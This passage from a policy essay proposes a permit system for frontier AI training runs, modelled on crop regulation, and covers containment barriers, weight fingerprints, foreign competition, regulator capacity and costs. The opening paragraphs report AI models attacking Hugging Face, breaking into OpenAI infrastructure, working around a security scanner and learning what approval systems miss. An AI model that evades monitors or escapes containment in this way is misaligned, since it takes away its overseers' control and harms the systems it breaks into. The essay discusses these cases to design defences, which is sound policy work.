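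Pollen from an engineered crop spreads passively, but an AI model can look for ways around its containment. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In another case, a model told its user that it was taking certain steps to get around a security scanner. OpenAI warns that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself, and that a model working for a long time can learn what an approval system fails to catch.

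This undermines the arithmetic by which three independent barriers fail together only once in a million times. Suppose instead that the first barrier fails once in 100 times, and that a model able to defeat it has an even chance of defeating each of the other two:

**1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/400**

The developer can reduce this dependence by using different kinds of barriers, including some that don't rely on software, such as a missing cable. It should also have its strongest models attack all the barriers in a single test, since testing each one separately would not show how breaching one helps breach the next.

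APHIS could clear MON 87411 together with its descendants because a maize line stays much the same from one season to the next. A developer can change a model in an afternoon, so the permit covers a particular set of weights, along with the model's safeguards and tools. A digital fingerprint identifies the weights. It is a short number calculated from the file, and it changes if any weight does. Anthropic's framework would require a new public report when a developer broadly releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones, or offers a similar model under materially weaker safeguards. Under the permit's more exact rule, the developer repeats the tests for the named risks after any change to the weights. If every score stays within the approved range, the developer only has to notify the office. If one doesn't, the model returns to the stage that required that evidence.

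Finally, crops stay in use for decades, but a developer may replace its model within a year, before any slow harms become visible. Monitoring results therefore have to count toward the review of the model's successors, and a serious incident with one model should stop related runs until the developer knows whether they share the fault. The faster pace also helps the office, because a developer can repeat a test on identical copies of a model thousands of times in a week, whereas a plant breeder gets perhaps one field season a year.

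### Foreign and open-weight developers

The office has no power over a developer in another country. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* (July 2026) argues that China's best models are only months behind American ones, and that most of them are open-weight, so anyone can download them. It says a permanent American ban on the Chinese models would be unworkable, because China's home market would sustain their makers, and undesirable, because many American companies rely on them. It also warns that if regulators held back several generations of models like Claude Mythos and then released them, society would face a sudden jump in capability instead of gradual change.

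A 124-day path to release uses up a good part of a lead measured in months. The delay gives defenders time, since they get the model during the outside trial and can fix flaws before similar abilities spread. The time limits also make it harder for the office to build up a backlog of unreleased models. But if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model, keeping the domestic one from customers does little to prevent misuse, and the office should shorten the outside trial.

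The case for sealed training depends less on what other countries publish, because a model that breaks out of its developer's network can do damage either way. In its proposal for shared thresholds, OpenAI recognizes that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to rivals. A permit requirement removes that disadvantage against domestic rivals but not against foreign ones.

### Whether regulators know enough

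The US government's testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has a budget of $15 million, enough to pay for about three idle days on the hypothetical developer's chips. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for the center. A fee of 3 percent of each run's cost would raise about $17 million from this run alone, so money is probably the easier part of the problem.

People with the right skills are scarcer. The Economist thinks companies have more expertise than governments and points to finance and electric power, where industry bodies carry out oversight under government supervision. Khan observes that with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would put examiners inside the companies, as the government does with large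 banks and nuclear plants, and have agencies publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months. That deadline looks optimistic because so many of the measures don't exist yet.

If private examiners take part, the developer shouldn't choose or pay them directly. Sexton warns that auditors who depend on the companies they audit could become rubber stamps. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random and paying evaluators from a common fund, and the permit adopts both measures.

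Westover's deeper objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Under commercial pressure, examiners might approve such models anyway, and developers would continue as before with an official endorsement. This objection is hard to answer for general release, but for sealed training the office can examine barriers, alarms and stopping times, which are more ordinary engineering. The office should therefore be willing to keep a model at an early stage if the evidence for the next one doesn't exist, and to say so publicly.

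### Whether large firms would benefit

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that the cost of monitoring will raise the barrier to building frontier models. At OpenAI's estimate of 20 percent, monitoring all the reinforcement learning in the hypothetical run would cost about $44 million. With $11 million for the open search and $17 million in fees, the total comes to $72 million, or 13 percent of the cost of the run. A developer that can raise $556 million can probably raise that too.

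Fixed costs are harder on small companies. If an application took $10 million of staff time whatever the size of the run, it would add 1.8 percent to the cost of this run but 18 percent to the cost of one of 10^26 operations. Khan calls such requirements a "tollbooth" for startups entering the frontier. Anthropic proposes covering only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would spare startups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

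The office could lower the fixed cost directly. *Certified Safe* would let a regulator certify data centers in advance, so a small developer could rent a secure one instead of building it. The office can also publish its tests and run some of them itself. Under European organism law, an authority can use one applicant's risk data for another only with the first applicant's consent. Without that consent, the newcomer has to produce the data again. To avoid this, a permit system for training runs could protect the details of each model but make test methods and known failures available to everyone.

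### Benefits that arrive late

A model that stays sealed doesn't help anyone find a drug or fix a power grid. Sexton, who supports mandatory review, concedes that the FDA can take years to act, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that Americans got in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. The people such delays hurt are hard to identify, so regulators hear much more about products they wrongly approve.

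A rough calculation shows what the permit would have to achieve. Suppose the model would bring society $50 million in benefits a day and the permit delays all of them by 120 days, at a cost of $6 billion. Suppose also that the worst plausible accident would do $1 trillion in damage. The permit is then worth the delay if it lowers the chance of that accident by more than:

**$6 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.6 percentage points**

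Nobody knows whether the reduction would reach 0.6 points. It could easily be smaller for a familiar run, which is a good argument for the lighter route, but 0.6 points doesn't seem hard to reach for a model that has just learned to break into hardened networks. The calculation also overstates the benefits lost over the 120 days, because employees and 50 outside organizations would be using the model for much of that time. Those organizations could include some of the hospitals and power companies with the most to gain.
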